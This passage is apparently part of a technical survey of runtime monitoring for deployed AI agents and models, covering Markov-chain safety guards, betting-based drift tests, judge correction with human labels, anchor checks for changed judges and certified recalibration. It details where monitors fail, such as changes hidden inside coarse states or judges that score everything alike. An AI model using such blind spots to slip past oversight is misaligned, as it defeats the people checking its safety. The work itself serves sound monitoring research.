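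A program called a model checker uses the chain to calculate, for each state, the probability that a run will stay safe from then on. If this probability falls below a threshold, θ, the guard intervenes. For example, if θ is 0.9 and the probability is 0.86, the guard can stop the run or add a warning to the agent's prompt that names the rule, the current state and the dangerous transition.

### Safety gained and tasks lost

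Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the guard on simulated household tasks with an agent built on GPT-4o-mini. They learned each chain from 30 runs.

| Guard | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the run, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the run, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the run, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the run, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

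Without a guard, the percentages of unsafe and completed runs add up to 100%, so each run apparently counted as one or the other. We can therefore estimate the error rates of the version that stops runs. At θ = 0.9, it prevented 94% of the unsafe runs but also stopped about 82% of the runs that would have finished safely. At θ = 0.5, it prevented 47% of the unsafe runs and stopped about 31% of the safe ones. A guard that stopped runs at random would stop the same share of both kinds, so the chain's predictions were only moderately better than chance.

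Warning the agent worked much better, cutting unsafe runs by 65% while keeping 80% of the original completions. But at the same threshold, the version that stops runs stopped about 87% of them, so nearly every run must have received a warning. Much of the gain may therefore have come from reminding the agent of the rule, whether or not the prediction was accurate. The experiment did not include the natural comparison, an agent that gets the rule in every prompt.

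The guard also ran on Apollo, a driving system that does not use a language model. In seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic law, it always warned beforehand. At θ = 0.3 it raised no false alarms on safe drives, and its warnings came an average of 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead, depending on the scenario. In three of the seven, the average was under one second. At θ = 0.5 it flagged 75% of the safe drives, and at θ = 0.7 it flagged all of them. The longest warning that Wang, Poskitt and colleagues report, 38.66 seconds, was at θ = 0.7.

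Running time is a minor obstacle. In the household tests, calculating the result afresh took about 430 milliseconds per decision. Because the chain never changes during use, the guard can store the result for each state, which cut the delay to less than 50 milliseconds for chains of up to 32 states. In the driving tests, the delay was about 100 milliseconds.

### What the guarantee covers

ProbGuard comes with a "probably approximately correct" guarantee. Let p be the true probability that a run stays safe and p̂ the probability calculated from the learned chain. With enough past runs,

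Pr(|p̂ − p| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the outer probability is over the runs that the team happened to collect. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the calculated risk is within 10 percentage points of the true one, with 95% confidence.

For these values, the household tasks would have needed between 530 and about 100,000 runs each. The range is wide because small errors in single transitions can add up over a long run. The conditioning number measures this amplification, and the data required grows with its square. It was between 1 and 481 for the household chains but at least ten million for driving, where the car stays in the same state more than 99.9% of the time. For driving, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues instead used a weaker guarantee that covers only the particular risk the guard calculates and needs 185 to 1,016 runs. They had 30 runs per scenario in both domains, so, as they acknowledge, none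 of the guards they tested had either guarantee.

Even with enough runs, the guarantee covers only sampling error. It assumes that the agent behaves like a Markov chain over the chosen states and that it keeps behaving as it did when the team collected the runs. The guard can break the second assumption, because the team collected the runs without it and its warnings change how the agent behaves.

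A team can test the first assumption. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) does so by comparing the chain with one that also takes the previous state into account. It separately checks whether the chain predicts how many steps successful runs take. On 15 sets of artificial runs with a longer memory, the simple chain passed the timing check every time but failed the comparison every time, so a chain can get the timing right even when its basic assumption is false.

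### One chain for many kinds of task

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, tested the assumption that an agent's next state depends only on its current one. They used 357 runs of an agent built on Claude Sonnet, which carried out 40 simulated office and technical tasks. Their states are five risk levels, from safe to violated, based on what data the agent has seen, which tools it has used and whether its actions can be undone. Adding the previous state improved predictions of the next one from 75.3% to 81.6%, and a formal test rejected the assumption. They still used the simpler model, because a guard that also used the previous state detected no more violations.

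If P is the table of transition probabilities, the chance of a violation within h steps is an entry in P^h, the product of h copies of P. Dhodapkar and Pishori's chain has no state for finishing a task, so without a limit on steps it gives every run a 100% chance of a violation. This design leads to their conclusion that every unsupervised agent will eventually violate safety, although only 4% of their system administration runs contained a violation.

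The guard, which uses a separate chain for each type of task, caught 94.7% of the violating test runs and flagged 11.8% of the safe ones. The type of task alone could explain this result. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with 6 of the 157 technical runs. Flagging every communication and data-handling run but no technical runs would catch 97% of the violations in the full collection and flag 12% of the safe runs.

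The same differences can make a single chain for all tasks inaccurate when the mix of tasks changes. At the second-lowest risk level, the chance of a violation within five steps was 85% in communication tasks and below 5% in technical ones. The pooled chain gives 46%, which is wrong for both. If customers submitted more communication tasks, the true average would rise even though the agent handled each kind of task as before.

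### A worked example of an outdated chain

Suppose a team has learned a chain with three states, called normal, risky and unsafe, and that it was exactly right before release. From the normal state, the agent becomes risky with probability 0.02 and otherwise stays normal. From the risky state, it returns to normal with probability 0.45, stays risky with probability 0.50 and becomes unsafe with probability 0.05, so one visit in ten ends badly. The unsafe state is permanent. Let n_h and r_h be the chances of becoming unsafe within h steps, starting from normal and from risky. Both are zero when h is 0, and after that

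n_h = 0.98 n_(h−1) + 0.02 r_(h−1)

r_h = 0.05 + 0.45 n_(h−1) + 0.50 r_(h−1).

Repeating the calculation 50 times gives a risk of 8.9% from the normal state. If an update raises the probability of moving from normal to risky to 0.06 and changes nothing else, the true risk over 50 steps rises to 23.0%, but the frozen chain still gives 8.9%.

Using the old chain, a guard that tolerates a risk of up to 10% would not intervene while the agent was in the normal state, although with an accurate chain it would intervene immediately. It would still intervene once the agent became risky, because the old chain estimates the risk in that state at 17.7%. A guarantee with ε = 0.1 would not have covered the change. It would have put the risk before release at no more than 18.9%, less than the new risk.

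The team can test for the change by betting on it, in the same way as with a monitor's flag rate. Each step from normal to risky multiplies the evidence by 0.06/0.02 = 3, and each step on which the agent stays normal multiplies it by 0.94/0.98, or about 0.959. If the new probability is 0.06, the logarithm of the evidence grows on average by

0.06 ln 3 + 0.94 ln(0.94/0.98) ≈ 0.0267

per step. At α = 0.05 the alarm goes off when the evidence reaches 20, which takes about ln 20/0.0267, or 112, observed steps from the normal state.

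The agent needs about 126 steps to produce these observations, including the steps it spends in the risky state. By then, a single agent would have about a 49% chance of having become unsafe. A company that combines the steps from a thousand simultaneous runs would have enough data almost at once. The test is therefore much better at showing that a deployment has changed than at stopping a single run before it becomes unsafe.

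### Updating the model during use

A monitor can correct an outdated chain by continuing to learn. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a program that adds each tool call to its model as the agent works and regularly reruns the model checker. The model is a Markov decision process, which separates the agent's choice of tool from the chance result of using it, such as whether a set of tests passes. The program can estimate the highest achievable probability of success and the expected number of steps to the end. A very high expected number of steps would suggest that the agent is stuck in a loop.

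There is much less evidence for AgentGuard than for ProbGuard. Koohestani connected it to RepairAgent, an agent that fixes software bugs, and showed that the parts work together. The paper does not measure how many failures AgentGuard detects, how often it raises false alarms or whether it makes the agent safer.

If a program that updates continuously averages over everything it has seen, old data dominate its estimates. In the worked example, 5,000 steps at the old probability followed by 112 at the new one would give an estimate of about 2.1%, barely above the original 2%. Discarding old data faster makes the estimate more responsive but noisier. To detect changes since release, a team also needs to keep the original chain as a frozen reference, as with a drift test on scores.

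AgentGuard requires developers to define the states by hand. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) instead derives them from logs, using a decision tree that groups situations by which tool the agent is likely to use next. It then flags runs that are improbable under the learned model. In a test on 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 abnormal artificial runs of an agent that reads and writes files, it detected runs with an unusual length or an unusual balance of reading and writing, but raised many false alarms about the balance. The researchers suspect that some states combine different kinds of behaviour, and they have not yet built the step that would split them.

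### Testing a model with uncertain probabilities

The 112-step figure assumes that the original 0.02 was exact. If the team had estimated it from 10 transitions in 500 steps, the true value could easily be from 0.01 to 0.04. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* extends the remedy of betting against a range to models that give a range for each transition probability. A bet counts as fair only if its average payoff is at most 1 under every set of probabilities that the ranges allow.

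In the example, when the new value is 0.06, the best fair bet compares it with the nearest allowed value, 0.04. This bet multiplies the evidence by 1.5 each time the agent becomes risky and by about 0.979 each time it stays normal. The alarm then takes about 660 steps to go off instead of 112.

The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, as long as the agent's next-step probabilities stay within the ranges regardless of what happened earlier in the run. The probabilities may vary from step to step within those ranges, so the agent need not behave like a Markov chain. But if an unchanged agent's behaviour depends on earlier states, as in Dhodapkar and Pishori's runs, its probabilities may fall outside ranges that allow only for sampling error. The guarantee then no longer applies, and the monitor may raise a false alarm. The team would need wider ranges or more detailed states,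 both of which slow detection.

The test also has to learn what to bet on, so it splits its stake among 300 randomly chosen betting rules, and the rules that win come to dominate the total. If the logarithm of the best rule's wealth grows by g per step, that rule alone would raise the alarm after about log(1/α)/g steps. The paper proves that, as α gets smaller, an ideal mixture of all the rules takes at most about as long as the best one. At ordinary values of α, learning can still add many steps. In one example with α = 0.05, the best fixed rule took about 175 steps on average and the mixture took about 350.

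### Changes that the states hide

This limit on the alarm time holds only if some rule in the family makes money under the new behaviour. The paper illustrates the problem with an agent that moves left or right along a line. The model predicts that the agent will slip the wrong way 25% of the time, give or take 10 percentage points. But a wind blows to the right, so the agent slips on 5% of its moves to the right and 45% of its moves to the left. If it tries both directions equally often, it still slips 25% of the time overall, as the model predicts.

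*Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) had proposed a monitor that scores how well a model predicts each next state. A monitor that uses only these scores can never detect the wind, however long it runs, because outcomes with a predicted probability of 25% do occur 25% of the time. The new test can detect the wind if it is also given the agent's position. In experiments on grids of this kind, it detected nearly twice as many changed runs with the position as without it. The experiments covered 925 cases, none of which involved a language-model agent. The false-alarm rate stayed below 5% in every case where the model was still correct.

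Changes can cancel out in the same way inside a single state of an agent's chain. Suppose the normal state covers both reading and editing files, and the agent switches between them at random, spending half its steps on each. It becomes risky after 1% of reading steps and 3% of editing steps, which gives the 2% in the worked example. If an update swaps the two rates, the overall rate is still 2%, and no test that uses only the three states can detect the swap.

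An update can also change what the agent does without changing its states. Dhodapkar and Pishori's labels depend on which tools and files the agent uses, and they note that their classifier cannot check whether the agent has removed personal details from an email. An agent that stopped removing them would pass through the same states as before, so more data would not reveal the change. The team would have to add this detail to the states, but each extra yes-or-no question can double the number of states, and learning the chain then takes more runs.

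## Telling a worse agent from a changed judge

People can read only a small share of what an agent produces, so they may miss even failures that any reader would notice, such as an agent no longer removing personal details from its emails. An automated judge can score everything, but its mistakes distort the team's estimate of how often the agent fails.

### Correcting a cheap judge with a few labels

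Suppose an agent completes 10,200 runs in a week and people check a random 200 of them. An automated judge scores every run and flags 12% of the 10,000 unchecked runs as failures. Among the 200 checked runs, the judge flags 26 (13%), while people find 36 failures (18%). The judge's rate is 5 points too low on the checked runs, so the team adds 5 points to its 12% rate on the unchecked runs and estimates that the agent fails 17% of the time.

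Statisticians call this prediction-powered estimation. In general,

estimated failure rate = J_unchecked + (H_checked − J_checked),

where J is the share of runs that the judge flags and H is the share in which people find a failure. The judge's bias enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels on average, however bad the judge is. The checked runs do have to be a random sample of the same traffic. If people check only the runs that users complained about, the correction will be wrong.

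A good judge makes the estimate more precise. Suppose that in the example the judge missed 14 failures and flagged 4 acceptable runs. The corrected estimate then has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for the 200 labels alone, and the team would need about 330 labels to match that precision without the judge. A judge that flagged runs at random would make the estimate noisier than the labels alone. The team can guard against this by multiplying both judge terms by a weight, which should be close to 0 for a useless judge and close to 1 for an excellent one.

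*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* adds this correction to Podkopaev and Ramdas's test for harmful shifts, which here tracks the average failure rate since release. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays within a chosen limit, regardless of how accurate the judge is or how the traffic changes. This guarantee requires some true labels at every step, a failure measure with a fixed minimum and maximum, and a weight that depends only on earlier data.

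The correction made detection modestly faster. In one test, a small language model answered benchmark questions, and each step supplied one labelled answer and 15 unlabelled ones. The questions became harder at step 200, and the model's average error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280. The corrected monitor raised the alarm at about step 500, and a monitor that used only the labels did so at about step 530. The correction saved about 30 labels but required a second model to assess about 7,500 unlabelled answers. The alarm came earlier with better judges, at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 and step 509 with the weakest judge.

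The gain is small partly because a corrected estimate can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. With full weight on the judge, a single step's estimate can be anywhere from −1 to 2, and the statistical bound has to allow for this. The correction speeds up detection only if the judge reduces the noise enough to make up for the wider range.

Averaging over everything since release also delays the alarm, and the delay grows with the agent's time in use. In the test, the average took 80 steps to pass the tolerated level after the questions became harder. If the same deterioration had begun at step 2,000, the average would have taken about 800 steps. A team that wants to detect sudden failures in an old deployment should restart the average periodically or use a test based on recent runs.

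### Monitoring with no labels

The paper also tested a monitor that uses no labels after release. As noise gradually degraded a set of images, an image classifier's average error passed the tolerated level at step 600. The corrected monitor raised an alarm at about step 760 and the labels-only monitor at about step 800. The monitor without labels never raised one during the test.

Other methods look for signs of uncertainty. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, train a classifier so that they can sample many slightly different versions of its final layer. They measure how strongly these versions disagree with the classifier's usual answers on a batch of new inputs. An alarm goes off if the disagreement is higher than in 90% of batches from before release.

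With batches of 20 unlabelled inputs, this method missed most of the shifts on two of three public datasets, although every shift tested made the classifier worse. It detected 25% of the shifts in heart-disease records and 45% of those in a set of everyday images, at a permitted false-alarm rate of 10%. The heart results also varied widely between repeats, and the average detection rate was higher with 10 inputs than with 20. With 50 inputs, detection rose to 69% on the heart data and 74% on the everyday images. On the third dataset, images of tissue from different hospitals, the method detected 93% of shifts with 20 inputs. These tests did not involve language models, but they show that a method can work well on one kind of shift and poorly on another, and a team without labels cannot tell which kind it has.

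More data does not help if the inputs look the same and only the right answer has changed. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, simulated fraud detection with labels that arrive 30 to 180 days late. Monitoring without labels detected every shift that changed the transactions' features, but missed the shifts that changed only which transactions were fraudulent. The equivalent for an agent is a private repository that becomes public with no sign of the change in the agent's record.

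### Declines confined to one topic

Having people label outputs every day is expensive, so many teams use a stronger judge instead. *Who Drifted* (Yitao Li, 2026) describes a monitor in which a cheap judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scores every output, and a stronger one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores a sample at eight times the cost per call. The correction is the same as before, with the stronger judge's scores in place of human labels.

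Li tested the monitor on HelpSteer2, a public collection of chatbot answers that people have rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Li sorted the answers into six topics and ran a separate betting test for each of the 30 combinations of topic and rated quality. In the main simulation, only the helpfulness of creative writing got worse, and the cheap judge did not detect the decline.

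Suppose creative writing makes up a sixth of the traffic and its average score falls by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average over all topics then falls by only about 0.04. Li's monitor tolerates a fall of 0.05 to allow for errors in the baseline, so a pooled monitor with the same tolerance would have no excess fall to detect, however long it ran. The separate test for creative writing would measure the full fall of 0.25.

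In Li's simulations of a mild decline, the pooled monitor never raised an alarm, whether the strong judge scored 10%, 20% or 30% of the outputs. The separate tests detected the decline in only one of 60 runs at 10%, about half the runs at 20% and nearly three quarters at 30%. Splitting the traffic is therefore not enough if each part has too few labels.

Separate tests also need stronger evidence, and each topic supplies only part of the data. To keep the total chance of a false alarm within 10%, each of the 30 tests has to multiply its stake by 300 before it raises an alarm. With one pooled test for each of the five qualities, a factor of 50 would be enough. A team therefore has to choose a few groups in which a decline would matter, and a decline confined to a smaller group can still disappear in the average. Even with these groups, Li's monitor detected almost no declines in complexity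 or verbosity, where the cheap judge's scores were least informative.

### Scores that fall because the judge changed

When people supply the labels, a change in the cheap judge does little harm. The correction compares the judge's scores with people's labels on current outputs, so it adjusts to the new judge, and only the precision of the estimate changes. Li's monitor lacks this protection because it treats the strong judge's scores as the truth. If a provider's update makes the strong judge stricter, the scores fall even if the product is as good as before.

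Changing the judge model can shift scores by a large amount. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Brazilian exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000 and compared five pairs of older and newer models. The average score changed significantly in every pair. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 raised it by 45 points, and moving from 4.5 to 4.6 lowered it by 133. A school that switched from 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups could easily have concluded that its pupils' writing had become much worse.

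Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) call this problem "evaluator-replacement ambiguity" in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. They also found no significant change in the judge's accuracy in any of nine comparisons between successive releases of the MiniMax model, so a team can't assume that a newer judge's scores are more accurate.

The tests for changes in hosted models could show that the judge's provider has changed something, but not whether the change affects the scores. Li's solution is to keep running the judge on examples whose correct scores the team knows.

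### A fixed set of anchors

Before monitoring starts, the team sets aside a collection of outputs with human scores, called anchors. Li used 200. After every fifth live output, the current strong judge scores one anchor, chosen at random. If y is the judge's score and h the human one, both between 0 and 1, the monitor records

g = (y − h + 1)/2,

which is 0.5 when they agree, lower when the judge is stricter than people and higher when it is more lenient. The baseline, q, is the average of g over all the anchors when the original judge scored them. The judge doesn't have to agree with people at the start, because q includes any constant difference.

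A second e-process then tests whether the average of g is still q. A bet that the judge has become stricter multiplies its stake by

1 + λ(q − g)

after each anchor, where λ is the size of the bet and depends only on earlier results. Suppose the original judge scored anchors 0.05 too high on average, so q is 0.525. If the current judge scores an anchor 0.15 too low, g is 0.425, and with λ = 1 the stake grows by 10%. Another bet, with the sign reversed, covers a judge that has become more lenient. With two bets for each of the five qualities, the alarm goes off when any of the ten stakes has grown 100-fold. By Ville's inequality, this limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 10%.

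Only a change in the judge can systematically move its scores on the anchors, which are old outputs with fixed human scores. The agent does not regenerate the anchors, so the judge would score them the same way even if the agent got much worse or its users started asking for something completely different. A change in the judge affects its scores on both the anchors and live outputs, so it can set off both alarms.

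Li combines the alarms with a simple rule that allows a waiting period of W outputs. The verdict is:

- "none" if neither monitor raises an alarm;
- "judge" if the anchor alarm comes before the main alarm, or no more than W outputs after it;
- "system" if the main alarm goes off and the anchor alarm has not gone off by the end of the waiting period.

### Why the anchors have to be faster

Suppose the judge becomes stricter and nothing else changes. The scores of live outputs fall, so the main monitor collects evidence that the product is getting worse, while the anchor monitor collects evidence about the judge. If the main alarm goes off more than W outputs before the anchor alarm, the verdict is "system", and the team may withdraw a good update.

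Li showed that the rule can misattribute a change in the judge to the system by lowering the judge's scores by 0.25. With 200 anchors and one anchor score for every five outputs, the anchor alarm took a median of 120 outputs to go off, and the rule correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. With 50 anchors and one score for every 20 outputs, the median rose to 420 outputs, and the rule attributed the change to the system in 48 of the 60 runs. These runs used a short waiting period of 50 outputs.

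Scoring anchors more often probably matters more than having more of them, because each score adds evidence, while a larger collection mainly makes the anchors more representative. In a separate test with a stricter scoring prompt, Li kept the number of anchors at 200 and varied only how often the judge scored one. The median delay fell from 830 outputs to 430 as the frequency rose from one in 20 to one in five.

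Improving the main monitor by scoring more live outputs with the strong judge can make the verdicts less accurate. In the same test, with anchor scores after every fifth output, raising the share of live outputs the strong judge scored from 10% to 30% increased the share of judge changes that the rule misattributed to the system from 7% to 33%. A team that pays for more strong-judge scores therefore needs more frequent anchor scores or a longer wait. Waiting costs no money, but it delays the response to a real decline.

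### What the verdicts were worth

Li's main test of attribution used the stricter prompt, which told the same judge to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower of two scores when in doubt. Each simulated stream had 1,200 outputs, and any change took effect after the first 300. The table gives the verdicts on HelpSteer2 for 60 runs of each kind, with a waiting period of 300 outputs.

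| What changed | "None" | "System" | "Judge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 | 0 | 2 |
| Product only | 17 | 41 | 2 |
| Judge only | 0 | 3 | 57 |
| Product and judge | 0 | 7 | 53 |

Li counts the last two rows as 110 correct attributions out of 120, but in 53 of those 110 runs the product had also got worse. The rule returns "judge" in such cases by design, because the team can't trust the main alarm once the judge has changed. Across the whole table, 114 runs ended with the verdict "judge", and the product had declined in 55 of them. The product had declined in half of all the runs, so the verdict gives almost no information about whether it still works. A team that takes "judge" to mean the product is fine would miss real failures, so it should recalibrate the judge and then check the product again.

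A "system" verdict is more informative, because the product had declined in 48 of the 51 runs that ended with one. The main weakness is that the monitor missed 17 of the 60 real declines in the second row, even though the judge had not changed.

Shortening the wait to 50 outputs raised the number of wrong "system" verdicts in the last two rows from 10 to 29. On a second dataset, which contains summaries of Reddit posts, the stricter prompt lowered scores more, so the anchors reacted faster, and all 120 attributions were correct with a wait of 300.

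Li also replaced the judge with a different model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher scores. On HelpSteer2, the rule attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs, although in two of them the anchor alarm seems to have gone off before the change. This is good evidence that the anchors can detect a small change, but weak evidence that the rule can tell a changed judge from a worse product, because the main monitor reacts only to falling scores and a more lenient judge could not have set it off. On the summaries, the rule attributed the change to the judge in 50 of 60 runs and returned "none" in the other ten.

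The complete monitor cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score everything. A version that cost 21% missed most declines in the product.

### A rolling z-test on the same anchors

A more familiar way to watch the anchors is a rolling z-test, which Li describes as standard practice in industry. It compares the average gap over a recent window with the baseline and raises an alarm when the difference is too large to be likely by chance. The team repeats the test at the 5% level after each of the 240 anchor scores in a stream of 1,200 outputs.

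The z-test's false alarms accumulated, as they do whenever a team keeps repeating a fixed test. When nothing changed, the z-test raised a false alarm in 75% of the HelpSteer2 streams and 67% of the summary streams, while the e-process did so in 3% of each. The z-test often seemed faster, but in 16 of 60 HelpSteer2 runs with a real change, it raised its alarm before the change happened.

A team could also set a threshold by simulation. Li did this for the Page–Hinkley test, which adds up deviations from the average, using 60 streams without changes. The test raised false alarms in 8% of unchanged HelpSteer2 streams. It detected the stricter prompt in 65% of runs but the more lenient judge in only 8%, compared with 97% for the e-process.

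### Where anchors can mislead

The 10% limit on false anchor alarms holds only if the team knows the baseline exactly. The team did in Li's simulations, which reused stored scores, so an unchanged judge always gave an anchor the same score. Real judges, such as Claude Code's monitor, vary from one call to the next, so a baseline from one pass over 200 anchors will be slightly wrong. The team can score each anchor several times at the start and bet against a range of baseline values, as with any estimated baseline.

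The average gap can also stay the same while the judge becomes useless. Zhang and Yang (2026, *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*) had older and newer versions of three open-weight models score research proposals. The newer version of Mistral Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific criticisms of each. If a judge gave every anchor the old average score, the average gap would not change and Li's anchor alarm would not go off. The scores reaching the main monitor would also stay steady however bad the product became, so the verdict would be "none".

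Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 calls before a team adopts a new judge. The team should not use the judge if it gives more than half the anchors the same score or barely separates good anchors from flawed ones. If the ranking of the anchors has changed by more than the judge's normal variation, the team should rescore old outputs. Adjusting the scale is enough only if the ranking is stable and the average has moved.

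Even then, the shift on the anchors may not match the shift on other outputs. The newer Gemma model was stricter than the old one by 0.30 standard deviations on Zhang and Yang's anchors, but by only 0.11 on a wider set of proposals. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the difference was 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on the wider set. Anchors can show that the judge has changed, but a team that adds the anchor gap to its live scores could overcorrect or undercorrect.

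If the team knows when the judge changed and can still use the old version, it needs fewer anchors. Sunkavalli compared old and new scores for the same essays, which removes variation between essays from the noise. With 20 essays, this comparison detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, took about 100 essays.

The anchors can also become unrepresentative while the judge stays the same. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, point out that an unchanged judge can agree less with people when it meets new kinds of cases. Old anchors cannot reveal this. If the judge is too harsh on a new kind of request, live scores fall while anchor scores stay the same, and the rule wrongly indicates that the product got worse. Li recommends renewing the human labels periodically, mainly in case people's standards change,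 but the team would also need to add recent outputs. Human labels on a small random sample of live traffic would directly measure the judge's errors on the new cases.

Unlike the main monitor, Li's anchors are not divided by topic. If the judge became stricter only about code, the change might disappear in the average over all anchors. The main monitor could then raise an alarm about code first and lead to a wrong "system" verdict.

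Nobody has tested the method on agents. Li tested it on single chatbot answers and summaries, in simulated streams with one change at a known point. An anchor for a coding agent would be a complete stored trajectory, which costs more to score than a short answer and takes a person much longer to label. The anchor would also go out of date whenever the agent gained a new tool or changed its working style, even if the judge and people's standards stayed the same.

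## Renewing a guarantee after each change

An update to an agent can make its thresholds, baselines and anchors out of date all at once, so the team has to recalibrate, and each recalibration could be wrong. Suppose the team recalibrates after every update and is 95% confident each time that the error rate is within the bound it calculates. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one bound was wrong is 40% after ten updates and 99.4% after 100. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, show how to keep the total chance of a false alarm within 5% however many updates there are.

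### One error budget for every update

Dubey and Huo studied a system that answers multiple-choice questions with the help of documents retrieved from several private collections. It returns a set of possible answers, and a set that omits the right answer counts as a miss. For each change, the team takes four steps in a fixed order:

- select the next configuration, such as a new model or document collection, using anything observed so far;
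- calibrate its threshold on newly labelled questions that played no part in the selection;
- certify it by calculating an upper bound on its miss rate, called the allowance, that holds with a chosen probability;
- deploy it.

If the team instead calibrated several candidates on the same questions and picked the one with the best results, it would tend to pick one that did well partly by chance. Keeping the old model's threshold would leave the team with a certificate for a system it no longer uses.

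After deployment, a betting test checks whether misses exceed the allowance. Lucky bets or a wrong certificate can cause a false alarm, so the team can split a 5% limit on that risk into 2.5% for each cause. The betting test then raises the alarm when its stake has grown 40-fold. The chances of error for all the certificates the team will ever calculate must add up to no more than the other 2.5%.

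A team that will make at most 100 attempts can give each one 0.025%. A team that doesn't know how many it will make can give attempt number r a share of

2.5% × 6/(π²r²).

These shares add up to at most 2.5%, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. The table shows the allowance when the team calibrates on 1,000 questions and sets the threshold to miss 10% of the right answers on average.

| Attempt | Share of the error budget | Allowance |
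|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.52% | 12.1% |
| 2 | 0.38% | 12.7% |
| 10 | 0.015% | 13.7% |
| 100 | 0.00015% | 15.0% |

With equal shares of 0.025%, the allowance would be 13.6% every time. The open-ended schedule is therefore better for the first seven attempts and worse afterwards. Both schedules reduce the test's sensitivity, because it does not flag miss rates between 10% and the allowance. More calibration questions would narrow this range.

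Every attempt uses up a share, even if the team discards the result. Otherwise it could keep recalibrating until chance produced a flattering certificate.

The betting test keeps its accumulated evidence when the configuration changes. This makes a large difference if updates are frequent, because a test that restarts each time may never collect enough evidence. In one simulation, the configuration changed every 100 questions and the miss rate was 4 points too high. The continuous test detected the problem in 99.9% of runs. Two versions that restarted after each change, and divided their error budget among the restarts, detected it in 0.6% and 4.5%.

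The drawback is that an alarm shows only that some configuration exceeded its allowance, and that configuration may not be the current one. Suppose a bad update raises the stake to 30 before the team replaces the update with a good one. A short run of bad luck could then push the stake past 40.

### Which shifts raised an alarm

In the main test, a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with ten options per question. After 500 questions, each stream switched to a single subject. Dubey and Huo had separately measured whether the miss rate in that subject exceeded the allowance. All 210 streams with a harmful switch triggered an alarm within 5,000 questions, and none of the 222 streams with a harmless switch or no switch did. Many of the streams shared the same questions and calibration data, so the evidence is weaker than 432 separate deployments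 would give.

A related test raised alarms for switches to computer science and history but none when the researchers removed any one of the eight document collections. The monitor also raised no alarms in 99.7% of simulated streams where the scores changed but the misses did not. A test for any change in the scores raised alarms in up to 97% of such streams.

Shifts just above the allowance were harder to detect. In simulations with an allowance of 10%, an alarm went off within 5,000 questions in 60% of streams when the miss rate rose to 12.3%, and in about 99% when it rose to 14.6%. On QASC, a second set of questions, the continuous test detected only 40% of harmful shifts, compared with 3% for a restarted test.

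Dubey and Huo also replaced the 1.5-billion-parameter model with a weaker one. After recalibration, the new model missed 9.9% of right answers on average, close to the 10% target, but with the threshold set from the old model's scores, it missed 16.4%. The monitor's allowance in this test was 17.5% because each calibration used only 100 questions, so a miss rate of 16.4% would usually not have triggered an alarm. With so few labels, recalibrating first protected users more than the alarm could have.

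### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem covers questions with a fixed list of possible answers, not open-ended text, so it does not directly apply to an agent's trajectories. But the proof mainly requires a yes-or-no outcome and an allowance fixed beforehand. A team could therefore use the same scheme to limit the share of failures a monitor misses, if it could find enough new failures to calibrate on after every update.

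The certificate also assumes that the questions between two updates resemble the calibration questions. If they change and the miss rate rises above the allowance, an alarm is correct. If someone changes the system without a new certificate, the team depends on the alarm to notice. In a test where one document collection changed without a new certificate, the monitor detected 57% of the harmful changes. A simple check worked better, in which each part of the system sent a fingerprint of its current version with every message and the program compared it with the certified one. This reduced the share of later questions with a miss rate above the allowance from 29.8% to 0.4%. A company that rents its model can't rely on this check unless the provider reports versions accurately.

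Labelling is the main burden. With 1,000 new questions for the first calibration and for each of twenty updates, the total is 21,000 labels. Dubey and Huo cut the extra labels to 1,000 by having each new configuration score ordinary labelled questions while the old one was still answering them. This works only if the mix of questions stays the same throughout. It would be harder for an agent than for a question-answering system, because the new version would have to run without its actions taking effect.

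The guarantee holds with late labels only while the configuration stays the same and the delay does not depend on whether the answer was right. It does not ensure that the team's response to an alarm will fix the problem.

### Earning permission to answer

In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) withhold a system's answers until there is enough evidence that they are safe to release, whereas a monitor that raises an alarm lets the system work until there is enough evidence against it. Their method is meant for organisations, such as hospitals, that run their own specialised models and can tolerate errors in only a certain share of the answers they release.

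The model produces five answers to each question, and the share that agree measures its confidence. The method tests 15 confidence thresholds at once. For each threshold, a gambler bets against the claim that the failure rate of answers above it is at or above the allowed limit. Suppose the limit is 20% and answers above a certain threshold fail 10% of the time. With the best possible bet, a correct answer multiplies the stake by 0.90/0.80 = 1.125, and a wrong one halves it. If the 15 thresholds split a 10% chance of error equally, a threshold is approved when its stake has grown 150-fold, which takes about 137 answers in this example. The system then releases every answer that passes the lowest approved threshold.

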